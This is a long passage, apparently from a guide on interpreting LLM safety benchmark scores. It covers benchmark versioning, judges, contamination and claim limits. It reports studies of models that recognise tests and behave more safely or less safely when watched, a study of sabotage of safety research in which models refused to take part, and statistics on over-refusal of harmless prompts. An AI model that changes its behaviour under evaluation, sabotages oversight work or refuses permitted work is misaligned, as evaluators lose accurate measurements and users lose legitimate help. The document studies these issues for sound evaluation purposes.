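Further training can change safety scores while capability stays about the same. Scale AI's training lowered Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's FORTRESS risk score without reducing its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Scale also trained Bolt to decline profiling requests, which raised its refusal rate on them from 8% to 59%. Bolt's scores on instruction following stayed the same within the margin of error, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the tasks. The training took 27 hours of GPU time and cost about $186. If one model in a family is much safer than another, a small round of extra training might be the cause.

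In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues warned that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and recommended checking how strongly a new safety benchmark correlates with capability before relying on it.

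An evaluator can make a similar check by plotting safety scores against capability scores and comparing models of about equal capability. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its measure of intelligence. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, but CAISI compared its safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, a later model. Opus 4.6, which CAISI also included, was a closer match to GLM-5.2 in cyber capability.

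Whether to adjust safety scores for capability depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a large model is safer because it understands requests better, its users still benefit, so a buyer should look at the unadjusted scores. A developer that wants credit for its safety training should show that the model's safety improved more than its capability alone would predict.

### Is there one ability called safety?

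Some of the best recent evidence on this question comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose August 2026 study applied item response theory to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The theory comes from school exams, where a pupil who solves a hard problem has shown more ability than one who solves an easy one. A program estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from a table of who passed which question. Two pupils can then get comparable marks even if they answered different questions.

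The study treats models as pupils and safe responses as correct answers. It uses this formula for the probability that a model passes a prompt:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

This is the Rasch formula with the prompt's difficulty written as b and a new term, a, for the prompt's discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the prompt separates models whose ability is above its difficulty from those whose ability is below it. If a is 1, a model whose ability is 1 above the prompt's difficulty has a 73% chance of passing, and a model whose ability is 1 below has a 27% chance. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model is more able.

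CAISI combines the results of its capability tests using the Rasch model, which assumes that every question distinguishes between AI models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this assumption failed on all eight safety benchmarks they studied. Within each benchmark, some prompts distinguished between models roughly ten times as sharply as others.

"Ability" can be a misleading word for safety, because a model that refuses everything has the highest possible ability on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. The researchers therefore estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used 134 models to look for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

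| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models that refused more harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. Ability on the first two benchmarks had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging several refusal benchmarks with one over-refusal benchmark therefore rewards a model for refusing more of everything. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a model's rank on one doesn't predict its rank on the other.

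These results count against the strongest version of the safetywashing worry, which is that general capability raises every safety score, because models that did well on HarmBench usually did worse on OR-Bench-Hard. But the factors come only from safety benchmarks, so the analysis can't show whether a particular factor, such as truthfulness, rises with capability. An evaluator who relies on a truthfulness score should still check whether it does.

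The third factor, "contextual harm", is the least convincing. Of the eight benchmarks, the study scored only AdvBench and Health-ORSC by string matching, so this factor may partly measure how models phrase their refusals. Rescoring both with a language-model judge would help settle this. The researchers present the factor names as summaries of the pattern, and acknowledge that they can't cleanly choose between two factors and three from the data.

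The models also answered through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, so some open-weight models may have run at lower precision than their developers intended. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length.

An evaluator comparing models in a large family can start with the study's three short tests, one for each factor, with 25 prompts each. On models that the researchers had not used to choose the prompts, the tests reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Running all 75 prompts on 12 configurations requires only 900 answers. The evaluator can then run the full benchmarks first on the configurations that stand out. However, prompts that separated older models well may not separate new ones.

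## Comparing results across benchmark versions

Benchmark makers revise their tests as models improve, usually without changing the name. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different prompts or judges, and some of the gap between them may not be due to the models. The gap between the scores in the FORTRESS paper and those on Scale AI's leaderboard is one example.

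### What can change under one name

| Change | How it shows in the results | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Models move by different amounts | Dataset revision |
| Harm categories | The overall score moves, but scores in the old categories don't | Dataset revision, release notes |
| Judge | The same saved answers get different labels | Run settings |
| Rubric | Partly helpful answers change labels first | Code history, in the judge's instructions |
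| Threshold | Unsafe rates all move in one direction, while the judge's raw ratings stay the same | Code history |
| Aggregation | Only the headline score moves | Release notes |
| Default settings | The same prompts get different answers, often longer or shorter ones | Code history, run settings |
| Bug fixes | A few models move a lot and the rest hardly at all | Release notes, list of reported faults |

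An evaluator who has saved the answers and labels from both runs can trace a difference in the headline score back to its cause. If the labels match, the aggregation has changed. If the answers match but the labels don't, the cause is the judge, the rubric or the threshold. If the same prompts got different answers, and repeated runs don't normally differ that much, the evaluator should check the default settings and the software.

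Evaluation software alone can change a model's score substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations often differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and eventually traced them to different evaluation programs.

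Some updates are much narrower. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, changed only the formula that turns comparisons between models into ratings. The ratings changed, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Release notes are the easiest place to look for changes, but the maker may leave some out. The code history also shows small edits, such as a reworded instruction to the judge. Public datasets usually have a revision identifier that changes whenever someone edits a file. The evaluator should record the release number, the code version, the dataset revision and the date of the run, because a release number can mislead. In February 2025, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* announced the French edition as version 1.1, but the French result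 reports are labelled 1.0.

A single release can also contain several tests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes four:

| AILuminate test | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | A tenth of the practice set | Llama Guard |
| Offline practice | The full practice set | An open model such as Llama Guard |
| Online practice | About half of the full benchmark set | MLCommons' private judge |
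| Official | The complete hidden set | MLCommons' private judge |

MLCommons expects the offline practice test to behave broadly like the official one in most circumstances. But the two tests use different judges, and the original Llama Guard missed most of the harmful answers in the JailbreakBench comparison. A published score should therefore come with the name of the test as well as the release.

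### AIR-BENCH 2024 and AIR-BENCH Live

AIR-BENCH 2024 measures how well models refuse requests in 314 narrow risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., July 2026) presents a successor that uses software to search 16 government and policy sources for new rules. Language models then sort each rule into an existing category or propose a new one. This added 21 categories, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 335.

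Language models also rewrote all the old prompts, made an adversarial version of each new one, and translated both into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The judge's instructions for the old categories stayed the same.

Naphade and colleagues ran 14 models on the 2024 prompts and on the English part of the new set to find out how much harder the new version was. GPT-5.4-mini scored every answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a higher score is safer.

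| Model | Shift | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
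| Llama 3 8B | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Scores fell by 0.06 on average, or by 0.07 without the two perfect scores. Those two scores do not measure how hard either version is, because the providers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

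The uneven shifts changed the ranking. Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth. Llama 3 8B was 0.09 ahead of the larger Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts and 0.03 behind it on the new ones, so an evaluator comparing these two Meta models would have reached opposite conclusions about which was safer, depending on the prompt set.

Naphade and colleagues observe that the more compliant models had the largest drops. This fits the new scores better than the old ones, which would have been a poor guide to which models would drop. Kimi K2 had the highest old score of any open-weight model in the table, and Mistral Large, which complied most on both versions, lost only half as much as DeepSeek V3.2.

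The English part of the new set has 670 prompts, so a score near 0.6 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. Chance could therefore explain the improvements of 0.03 and 0.01, but the drops of 0.19 and 0.20 are far outside that margin.

The new categories can't explain the largest drops either, since they supply only 42 of the 670 prompts. If Kimi K2 had failed all 42 and done as well as before on the rest, its score would have fallen by about 0.05. The remaining 0.14 must come from the rewritten prompts, including their adversarial versions. Scoring the plain and adversarial prompts separately would show which contributed more to the drop.

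The effect of adding languages can also be mistaken for a change in the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 on the old prompts and 0.53 on the full new set, which covers four languages. Only 0.02 of that drop appears in English, and the remaining 0.12 comes from adding the other three languages.

### A lower score from a safer model

Suppose the new version of a benchmark lowers scores by 0.06 on average. A developer's old model that scored 0.80 on the old version would probably get about 0.74 on the new one. If its successor scores 0.78 on the new version, this suggests an improvement of about 0.04, even though the successor looks slightly less safe when 0.78 is compared directly with 0.80.

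That estimate assumes that the old model would shift by the average amount. The AIR-BENCH results show how much depends on this assumption:

| If the old model shifts like | Its score on the new version | Change in the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (+0.03) | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| The average model (−0.06) | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Kimi K2 (−0.19) | 0.61 | +0.17 |

The successor could be slightly worse than the old model or much better. The only way to find out is to run the old model on the new version of the benchmark, which anyone can do because the weights are open. The evaluator should compare the two models prompt by prompt, because in an unpaired comparison on 670 prompts, a difference of 0.04 could still be chance.

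Running the successor model on the old benchmark version is a weaker test. The old prompts may have been public while the developer was training the successor, so a good score could reflect contamination.

### AILuminate's moving reference

An AILuminate grade can change even if the prompts, the judge and the model all stay the same. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit. The other four depend on a ratio:

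ratio = model's violation rate / reference violation rate

A model with a ratio of 0.5 or less gets Very Good. Above that, it gets Good up to 1.5, Fair from 1.5 and Poor from 3. Ghosh and colleagues build the reference from the two small models that do best on the benchmark, where "small" means fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The reference rate is the higher of the two models' violation rates. A single good new model can therefore change it, as these invented figures show for a large model that violates the standard in 12% of its answers:

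| Violation rates of the small open models | Reference rate | Large model's ratio | Large model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 10% | 10% | 1.2 | Good |
| 4%, 5%, 10% | 5% | 2.4 | Fair |
| 3%, 4%, 5%, 10% | 4% | 3.0 | Poor |

The large model falls two grades even though its answers are unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and want that improvement to raise the standard for everyone. A changing reference makes sense for a buyer choosing among current models, but it makes the grades unsuitable for measuring progress over several years.

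There is no public sign that this has happened yet. In June 2026, MLCommons still labelled the safety benchmark version 1.0 and mentioned no new reference or regrading in its description.

The English and French editions have different references, and comparing them shows how much the reference matters. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* both give the limits of each grade as percentages. Poor starts at three times the reference rate, so dividing its starting percentage by three gives the reference rate.

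| Hazard | English reference | English limit for Good | French reference | French limit for Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 22.4% | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Defamation | 17.9% | 26.9% | 12.5% | 18.8% |

A model with a violation rate of 25% on self-harm would be rated Fair in English but Good in French. On defamation, a rate of 20% would be rated Good in English but Fair in French. The limits are also high in absolute terms, since a model tested in English can violate the standard in 36% of its answers on indiscriminate weapons and still be rated Good.

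Overall grades also differ between the editions. In the English table of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B has Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation has Good. In the French table, Gemma has Good and Mistral has Very Good. The references can't fully explain this difference, because the prompts and the models' command of each language differ too.

The judge also affects the grades. It tends to mark safe answers as violations, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that it does the same to the reference models, so much of the bias cancels out. If MLCommons replaced the judge, it would have to rescore the reference models too, or the bias would no longer cancel. Even with the same judge, the margin of error can span more than one grade, so a change of one grade may be due to measurement error. An evaluator who cites a grade should also give the model's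 violation rate and the reference rate, if MLCommons will supply them.

### Linking two versions

To compare scores from two benchmark versions, an evaluator needs anchor models, which are run unchanged on both. Open-weight models are the best choice because the evaluator can keep the files and be sure the models haven't changed. The anchors should range from strict to compliant and include an older member of the family under test. A model that scores 1.00 because of a filter is useless as an anchor. One anchor can't show whether the shift in scores is the same for every model, so the evaluator should use at least five or six if time allows.

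1. Keep every prompt, answer, label and setting from the old version.
2. Rescore the old answers with the new judge. This shows the effect of the judge alone.
3. Run the anchors on the new prompts with the same settings as before, and score them with the new judge. The remaining change comes from the prompts.
4. Publish the shift for each anchor as well as the average.
5. If the shifts agree to within the margin of error, link the two series. If they don't, start a new one.

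Stanford NLP (2024) keeps the kind of archive that the first step requires. One folder in release 1.7.0 of Stanford's HELM project contains the requests, the model's answers, the run settings and the score for each item from a run of Gemma 2 9B on a school mathematics test.

Invented results for four anchors show why the second step is worth the trouble:

| Anchor | Old prompts, old judge | Old prompts, new judge | New prompts, new judge |
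|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

From the first column to the last, A, B and C lose 0.07 to 0.09, while D loses 0.16. D loses 0.12 of that when the judge changes, whereas the new prompts lower every model's score by 0.04 to 0.06. Perhaps D's refusals include long explanations that the new judge misclassifies as help. People should label a sample of D's answers before anyone decides whether the two series can be linked.

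The shifts between AIR-BENCH 2024 and Live scores vary too much across models to link the two versions' scores. Among the 12 models without a perfect score, the average shift is −0.07 and the standard deviation is about 0.075. An evaluator who knew only a model's 2024 score could predict little more than that its shift would fall between −0.22 and +0.08. The 2024 and Live results therefore belong in separate series.

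Benchmark makers can make versions easier to link by keeping some old prompts in the new one. If the anchor models score the same on the shared prompts both times, the judge and the settings probably haven't changed, and a statistical model of prompt difficulty can put both versions on one scale. AIR-BENCH Live doesn't allow this because Naphade and colleagues rewrote every prompt. But shared prompts have also been public the longest, so they are the most likely to be in a new model's training data.

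Outsiders can't carry out this whole procedure on the official AILuminate test, because MLCommons doesn't release its judge or a log of individual prompts. MLCommons would have to provide any link between two versions. Evaluators of Nemotron models may also have no published result to start from. MLCommons lists Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super among the systems left out of the French results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted.

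Artificial Analysis uses "anchor" in a slightly different sense. It fixes GPT-5.5's rating at 1000 on AA-Briefcase. For its overall index, it freezes each model's rating when that model joins, which keeps the index stable as new models are added. But because the anchor's rating is fixed by definition, it can't show whether a new version is harder for some models than for others.

### When the judge is no longer available

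All three FORTRESS judges are closed models. If a company withdraws one of them, nobody can score a new model exactly as before. Within a version of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis limits the disruption by always giving the same rubric question to the same judge, but this works only while that judge is available.

What the evaluator can do depends on what survives:

| What survives | What the evaluator can do |
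|---|---|
| Old answers and the old judge's labels | Rescore the answers with a new judge and compare the labels one by one |
| Old answers only | Rescore them all and start the series again from the new labels |
| Old headline scores and the model's weights | Run the model again and score the new answers |
| Old headline scores only | Nothing; the scores stay in the old series |

The third row is an advantage of open weights, since a developer can withdraw a closed model, leaving only its score. If the old and new judges disagree, the evaluator needs a sample of answers with human labels to tell which judge was more accurate. It is best to collect those labels while the old judge is still running, so that it can score any new answers that people label.

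Naphade and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to score all 14 models on both sets of prompts, so their two columns are comparable with each other. They aren't directly comparable with AIR-BENCH 2024 scores that other people obtained with a different judge. GPT-5.4-mini is also a closed model that OpenAI could retire.

### Whether to change the benchmark at all

Scores from a benchmark that never changes gradually lose their meaning, even though they form an unbroken series. Developers learn to defend against known attacks, so old prompts stop distinguishing between models, and public prompts end up in training data. The law changes too. Naphade and colleagues cite a 21.3% rise in mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries between 2023 and 2024. A fixed list of harms from 2024 has no category for model-weight theft, so a model could help with it and still get a perfect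 score.

Each update also means that older models need rerunning and that developers can quote whichever version makes their model look better. Automated updates could make this worse by producing new versions faster than anyone can link them to earlier ones. In AIR-BENCH Live, people review the new rules and categories, but the software can also generate prompts without human review. One family of models writes, criticises and judges the prompts.

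On balance, benchmarks should change, but on a schedule. A maker could collect new prompts all year, publish them together as one numbered release, and run the old and new versions side by side for a few months. Serious scoring bugs need to be fixed sooner, but a maker who has kept the models' old answers can correct the old scores too. An evaluator with two weeks of access should choose the version before seeing any results. The main score should normally come from the new version, and if the developer wants to claim an improvement over last year's model, that model needs to be run on the new version too.

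## What the scores can and cannot support

A developer with a good safety score will want to use it to make claims about its models. Broader claims need more evidence from outside the benchmark run.

| Claim, from narrow to broad | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 12% of these prompts under these settings | Saved answers, exact settings and a judge checked against people |
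| It would do about as well on similar requests | An interval, varied prompts, and signs that the model had neither trained on the test nor reacted to being tested |
| The new family is safer than the old one | Every model in both families on the same benchmark version, both error rates, and several benchmarks that agree |
| The family is safe to release | Tests of dangerous capabilities, modified copies and likely uses, plus a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

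The last claim includes a value judgement, so test results can inform it but can't settle it.

Gautam and colleagues write such limits into their scoring tool, SimpleAudit, as a "claim contract". When the scenarios, judge and settings are fixed, the tool supports claims about which model scored higher, in which categories, and how often each failed severely. The contract rules out claims of universal safety, complete coverage of hazards or fitness for deployment. In their tests, the tool reliably told ordinary models from copies with refusals removed. They point out that this shows only that the scores respond to the model's behaviour, not that they measure the property they are said to measure (construct validity).

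Even the narrowest claim can be wrong if the score doesn't measure only what it is supposed to. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a judge meant to detect successful attacks flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts, because it was detecting any answer that wasn't a refusal. Anzen Research, which audited the open-weight model Kimi K3 in August 2026, warns that some of its refusal figures partly measure the hosting provider's filters.

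### New prompts and familiar ones

A model that refuses a request may comply when the same request is worded differently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the main over-refusal benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a small change in wording would change the outcome. An evaluator can check this by writing five versions of each of 50 prompts, though the resulting 250 prompts won't be independent.

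Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in a model's training data, is harder to check and can happen by accident. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier of the same name that detects unsafe text. Before reporting results, its developers compared six public benchmarks with their training data. The data contained the test sections of PL-Guard, which had looked like the ideal benchmark for the project. Only four of the six benchmarks passed the check.

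Those developers could search their own data, but outsiders usually can't. The search also matched only identical text, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, so it would have missed a paraphrase. An outside evaluator can ask the developer to run a similar search and report the method, but private or newly written prompts give more direct evidence.

Training aimed at a benchmark's harms is often legitimate, because a developer that wants its model to refuse weapons requests has to train it on some. *HARC* (2026), which compares safety training methods, found that one training set shared topics with its attack tests but no exact prompts. That rules out simple copying. However, *SDEval* (2025) warns that training data resembling the test can add to contamination, and a search for exact matches won't find the resemblance.

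Fresh prompts about the same harms help show how far an improvement extends beyond the benchmark. Suppose training lowers the unsafe-response rate by ten percentage points on a benchmark and by four on fresh prompts that other people wrote. Four points is the better estimate of the improvement on similar requests, provided both sets left equal room for improvement.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' results on fixed tests with their results on newly generated prompts. Two of the fixed safety tests had correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 with the new prompts, while a third had almost none. XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, also failed to predict over-refusal on the new prompts. Either contamination or saturation could explain such a result. On the new prompts, models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless borderline questions, a shortfall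 that a safety score alone would not show.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do well on new prompts because it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this makes the model more careful, the score will overstate how safely it behaves with real users.

Open-weight models can often distinguish test prompts from real ones. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found internal signals in Llama 3.3 70B that separate the two and correctly mark existing safety evaluations as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found similar signals in all six open-weight models they examined, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

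A model's size is a poor guide to the strength of its evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular increase with size across 15 models, but left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no regular increase, and within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 the signal was sometimes weaker in larger models. An evaluator therefore has to measure awareness in each model in a family.

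Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) counted such remarks in the open-weight models QwQ-32B and OLMo 3, the latter at three checkpoints. The remarks appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the safety benchmark. In OLMo 3, the rate was similar after the first two stages of later training and much higher after the last, which trains the model on tasks with checkable answers. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal of evaluation awareness in Olmo models grew during the first of these stages and then stayed stable. The last stage may therefore make a model more likely to mention a test without making it much better at recognising one.

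It is less clear how awareness of being tested affects a model's answers. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked awareness to safer scores, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that on FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its limits.

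A model's remarks about being tested may also accompany a change in its behaviour without causing it. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the internal activity linked to such remarks in QwQ-32B, the model refused less often, but the remarks themselves accounted for only 4% to 10% of that drop. About half came from an overlap between the parts of the model involved in recognising tests and in refusing. A high rate of remarks is therefore a reason to investigate a score, but it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour for the test.

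A model that never mentions being tested may still behave differently in tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no remarks about testing from most open-weight models in simulated agent tasks. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a Nemotron model to add certain labels to its code more often in test-like settings than in real ones, as a harmless stand-in for test-dependent behaviour. After they removed every detectable remark about testing from its reasoning, a gap of 7 points remained between the two settings. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points. The experiment shows that the behaviour can persist without the remarks, but because both models were deliberately trained to behave this way, it provides little evidence of how often ordinary models do so.

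Evaluators can at least measure the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a tool that tests whether models can tell test transcripts from real ones, and it works with any benchmark that runs on Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software. It measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether the model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that different measures of awareness were mostly uncorrelated. However, models that were better at detecting tests tended to be less swayed by how a harmful request was framed (a strong correlation of −0.79, which model size didn't explain).

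With reasoning on, the evaluator can also compare repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose 40% of answers mention a test and 5% of those are unsafe, while 15% of the other answers are unsafe. The overall rate is 11%, but the rate with real users could be nearer 15%. The evaluator has to compare answers within each prompt, because the prompts that look most like tests may be the most obviously harmful ones.

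### Conversations, languages and agent tasks

Most benchmarks in a typical selection send one message in English and score one reply. Their scores can support a narrow claim that states those limits. A claim about how a public agency's assistant will behave in Norwegian needs tests with Norwegian conversations, and an evaluator may find no safety benchmark that has them. Gautam and colleagues report that NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, has no safety component.

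One small test uses eight scenarios on safety and law. One model plays the user over several turns, the tested model replies, and a judge grades the whole conversation. For ordinary models, a single run typically landed 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, so one run could easily have put two models in the wrong order. With nine runs, the distance fell to 0.9 points. Borealis and Gemma 3 were both candidates for public-sector use, and which one was safer depended on the kind of scenario and on whether the comparison used the average score or the rate of severe failures. Eight scenarios are too few to represent everything citizens might ask, but the result is more relevant to a public agency than an English score from 500 single prompts.

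Lower AIR-BENCH Live scores outside English suggest that translation needs to be planned from the start. Agent tasks also need separate tests, because in CAISI's assessment GLM-5.2 refused most blunt hacking requests but none of the longer tasks. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) offers a starting point for testing conversations, with 70 new scenarios and changes that make them harder to recognise as tests.

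The British AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* shows how to word such a finding. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four closed models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", but also reported that two of the models, one of them a pre-release version, often refused to take part. A model that declines the work has less opportunity to sabotage it, so readers need to know about the refusals to interpret the sabotage result.

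### When benchmarks disagree about the same models

The third claim, that one family is safer than another, assumes that a different set of benchmarks would give a similar result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested this assumption on six models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the balance between refusing and answering.

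Each model answered the questions directly and in three other setups. In one it could use simple tools, in another a second copy of the model criticised its draft, and in the last, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part and combined the results. The study scored 60,112 answers.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in those scores. Much of that is because some benchmarks are harder than others, which does not prevent comparisons between models. It is more troubling that the models' relative positions depended partly on the benchmark. Differences between models that were consistent across benchmarks explained 1.5% of the variation, while differences that depended on the benchmark explained 1.9%.

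Gringras then estimated how well an average over the four benchmarks and four setups would separate the models:

G = V_models / (V_models + V_choices)

V_models measures stable differences between models, and V_choices measures how much their relative positions would move with another selection of benchmarks and setups. G ranges from 0, when all the differences come from the selection, to 1, when none do. The estimate of G was 0.251. Combined with the reported V_models of about 0.00069, this implies that models typically differ from their common average by 2.6 percentage points, while the selection typically shifts them by about 4.5 points.

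That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It rests on only five models, because another lacked usable sycophancy results. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight setups would give 0.51. Gringras claims only that these data can't justify using an average score to decide on a release, not that such a score is worthless.

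The four benchmarks also measure quite different things, so some disagreement is expected. Tests of the same behaviour can agree much better, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, although agreement is poor for some harms, such as privacy. The scores can therefore support the claim that a model refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor much more easily than the claim that it is safer overall.

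Question format can also change which model ranks higher. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 when both chose from listed answers (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus resisted more often when they wrote their own (75.0% to 60.0%). Part of the change may come from scoring, since a program marked the listed answers and a language model judged the written ones. The selection of questions may also matter, because Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5% on the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions.

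Scores from a bare model may not carry over to a product built around it. Map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and combines the results, lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points. On sycophancy, it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of the overall loss came from the test rather than the models' values, because the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models.

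Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and discloses this early in the paper. The main finding still holds when Opus is excluded from the results, with a loss from map-reduce of 5.6 points.

### What a refusal score says about modified copies

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals after release, so a refusal score applies only to the model as released, not to modified copies. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

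Suppose two model families know equally much about dangerous chemistry, but one refuses 99% of harmful requests and the other refuses 80%. The first is better for people who run the model unchanged, including a company whose customers might misuse its assistant. But the 19-point difference may disappear in modified copies. The model's capabilities would still limit the harm, so a claim that a model is safe to release needs capability tests that refusals don't affect. It also needs a comparison with what people can already get from other open-weight models.

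Specialists can test how well safeguards withstand tampering, but a good result shows only that the safeguards are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues see more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since a model is less likely to reveal what it never learned. Some studies found that filtering the data this way greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards, but one attempt with gpt-oss had no useful effect. A developer that relies on this method should publish capability results to show that it worked.

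Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards, so a bank that adapts an open-weight model for customer service should rerun the original tests on its own version before quoting the developer's score. Casper and colleagues also recommend studying staged release, in which the developer gives limited access first and watches for problems while it can still change its plans.

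### Why run the benchmarks at all

Benchmark scores are fragile but still worth the trouble, because several important uses need only the narrower claims that the scores can support.

Scores are useful for catching regressions. If a new checkpoint fails 40 prompts that the old one handled, the model's behaviour has changed, whether or not the prompts represent what real users ask. The comparison needs the same prompts, settings and scorer, and enough repeated runs to rule out chance. Contamination has little effect when comparing a compressed copy with its original, since both learned from the same data. But if the developer trained on the benchmark between two checkpoints, the score could rise while behaviour elsewhere got worse.

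The scores also show large gaps. In Gringras's study, changing only the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, so a five-point gap between results from two differently built tests means little. Lightning's 30.6-point gap between reasoning on and off is much stronger evidence, since it comes from one benchmark and one model. A gap between two different models is equally strong evidence if filters were handled the same way for both and the gap persists with a second scorer and a second benchmark of the same behaviour.

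Outsiders can use scores to check a developer's claims if the developer names the exact checkpoint, settings and benchmark version, and if the prompts and the judge are available. A failed check is usually more informative than a successful one, because one confirmed unsafe answer disproves the claim that a model "always refuses", but even 500 safe answers can't prove it. People still have to read the failures, because the judge may be wrong or the model may have treated the request as an exercise in following instructions.

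### Writing the report

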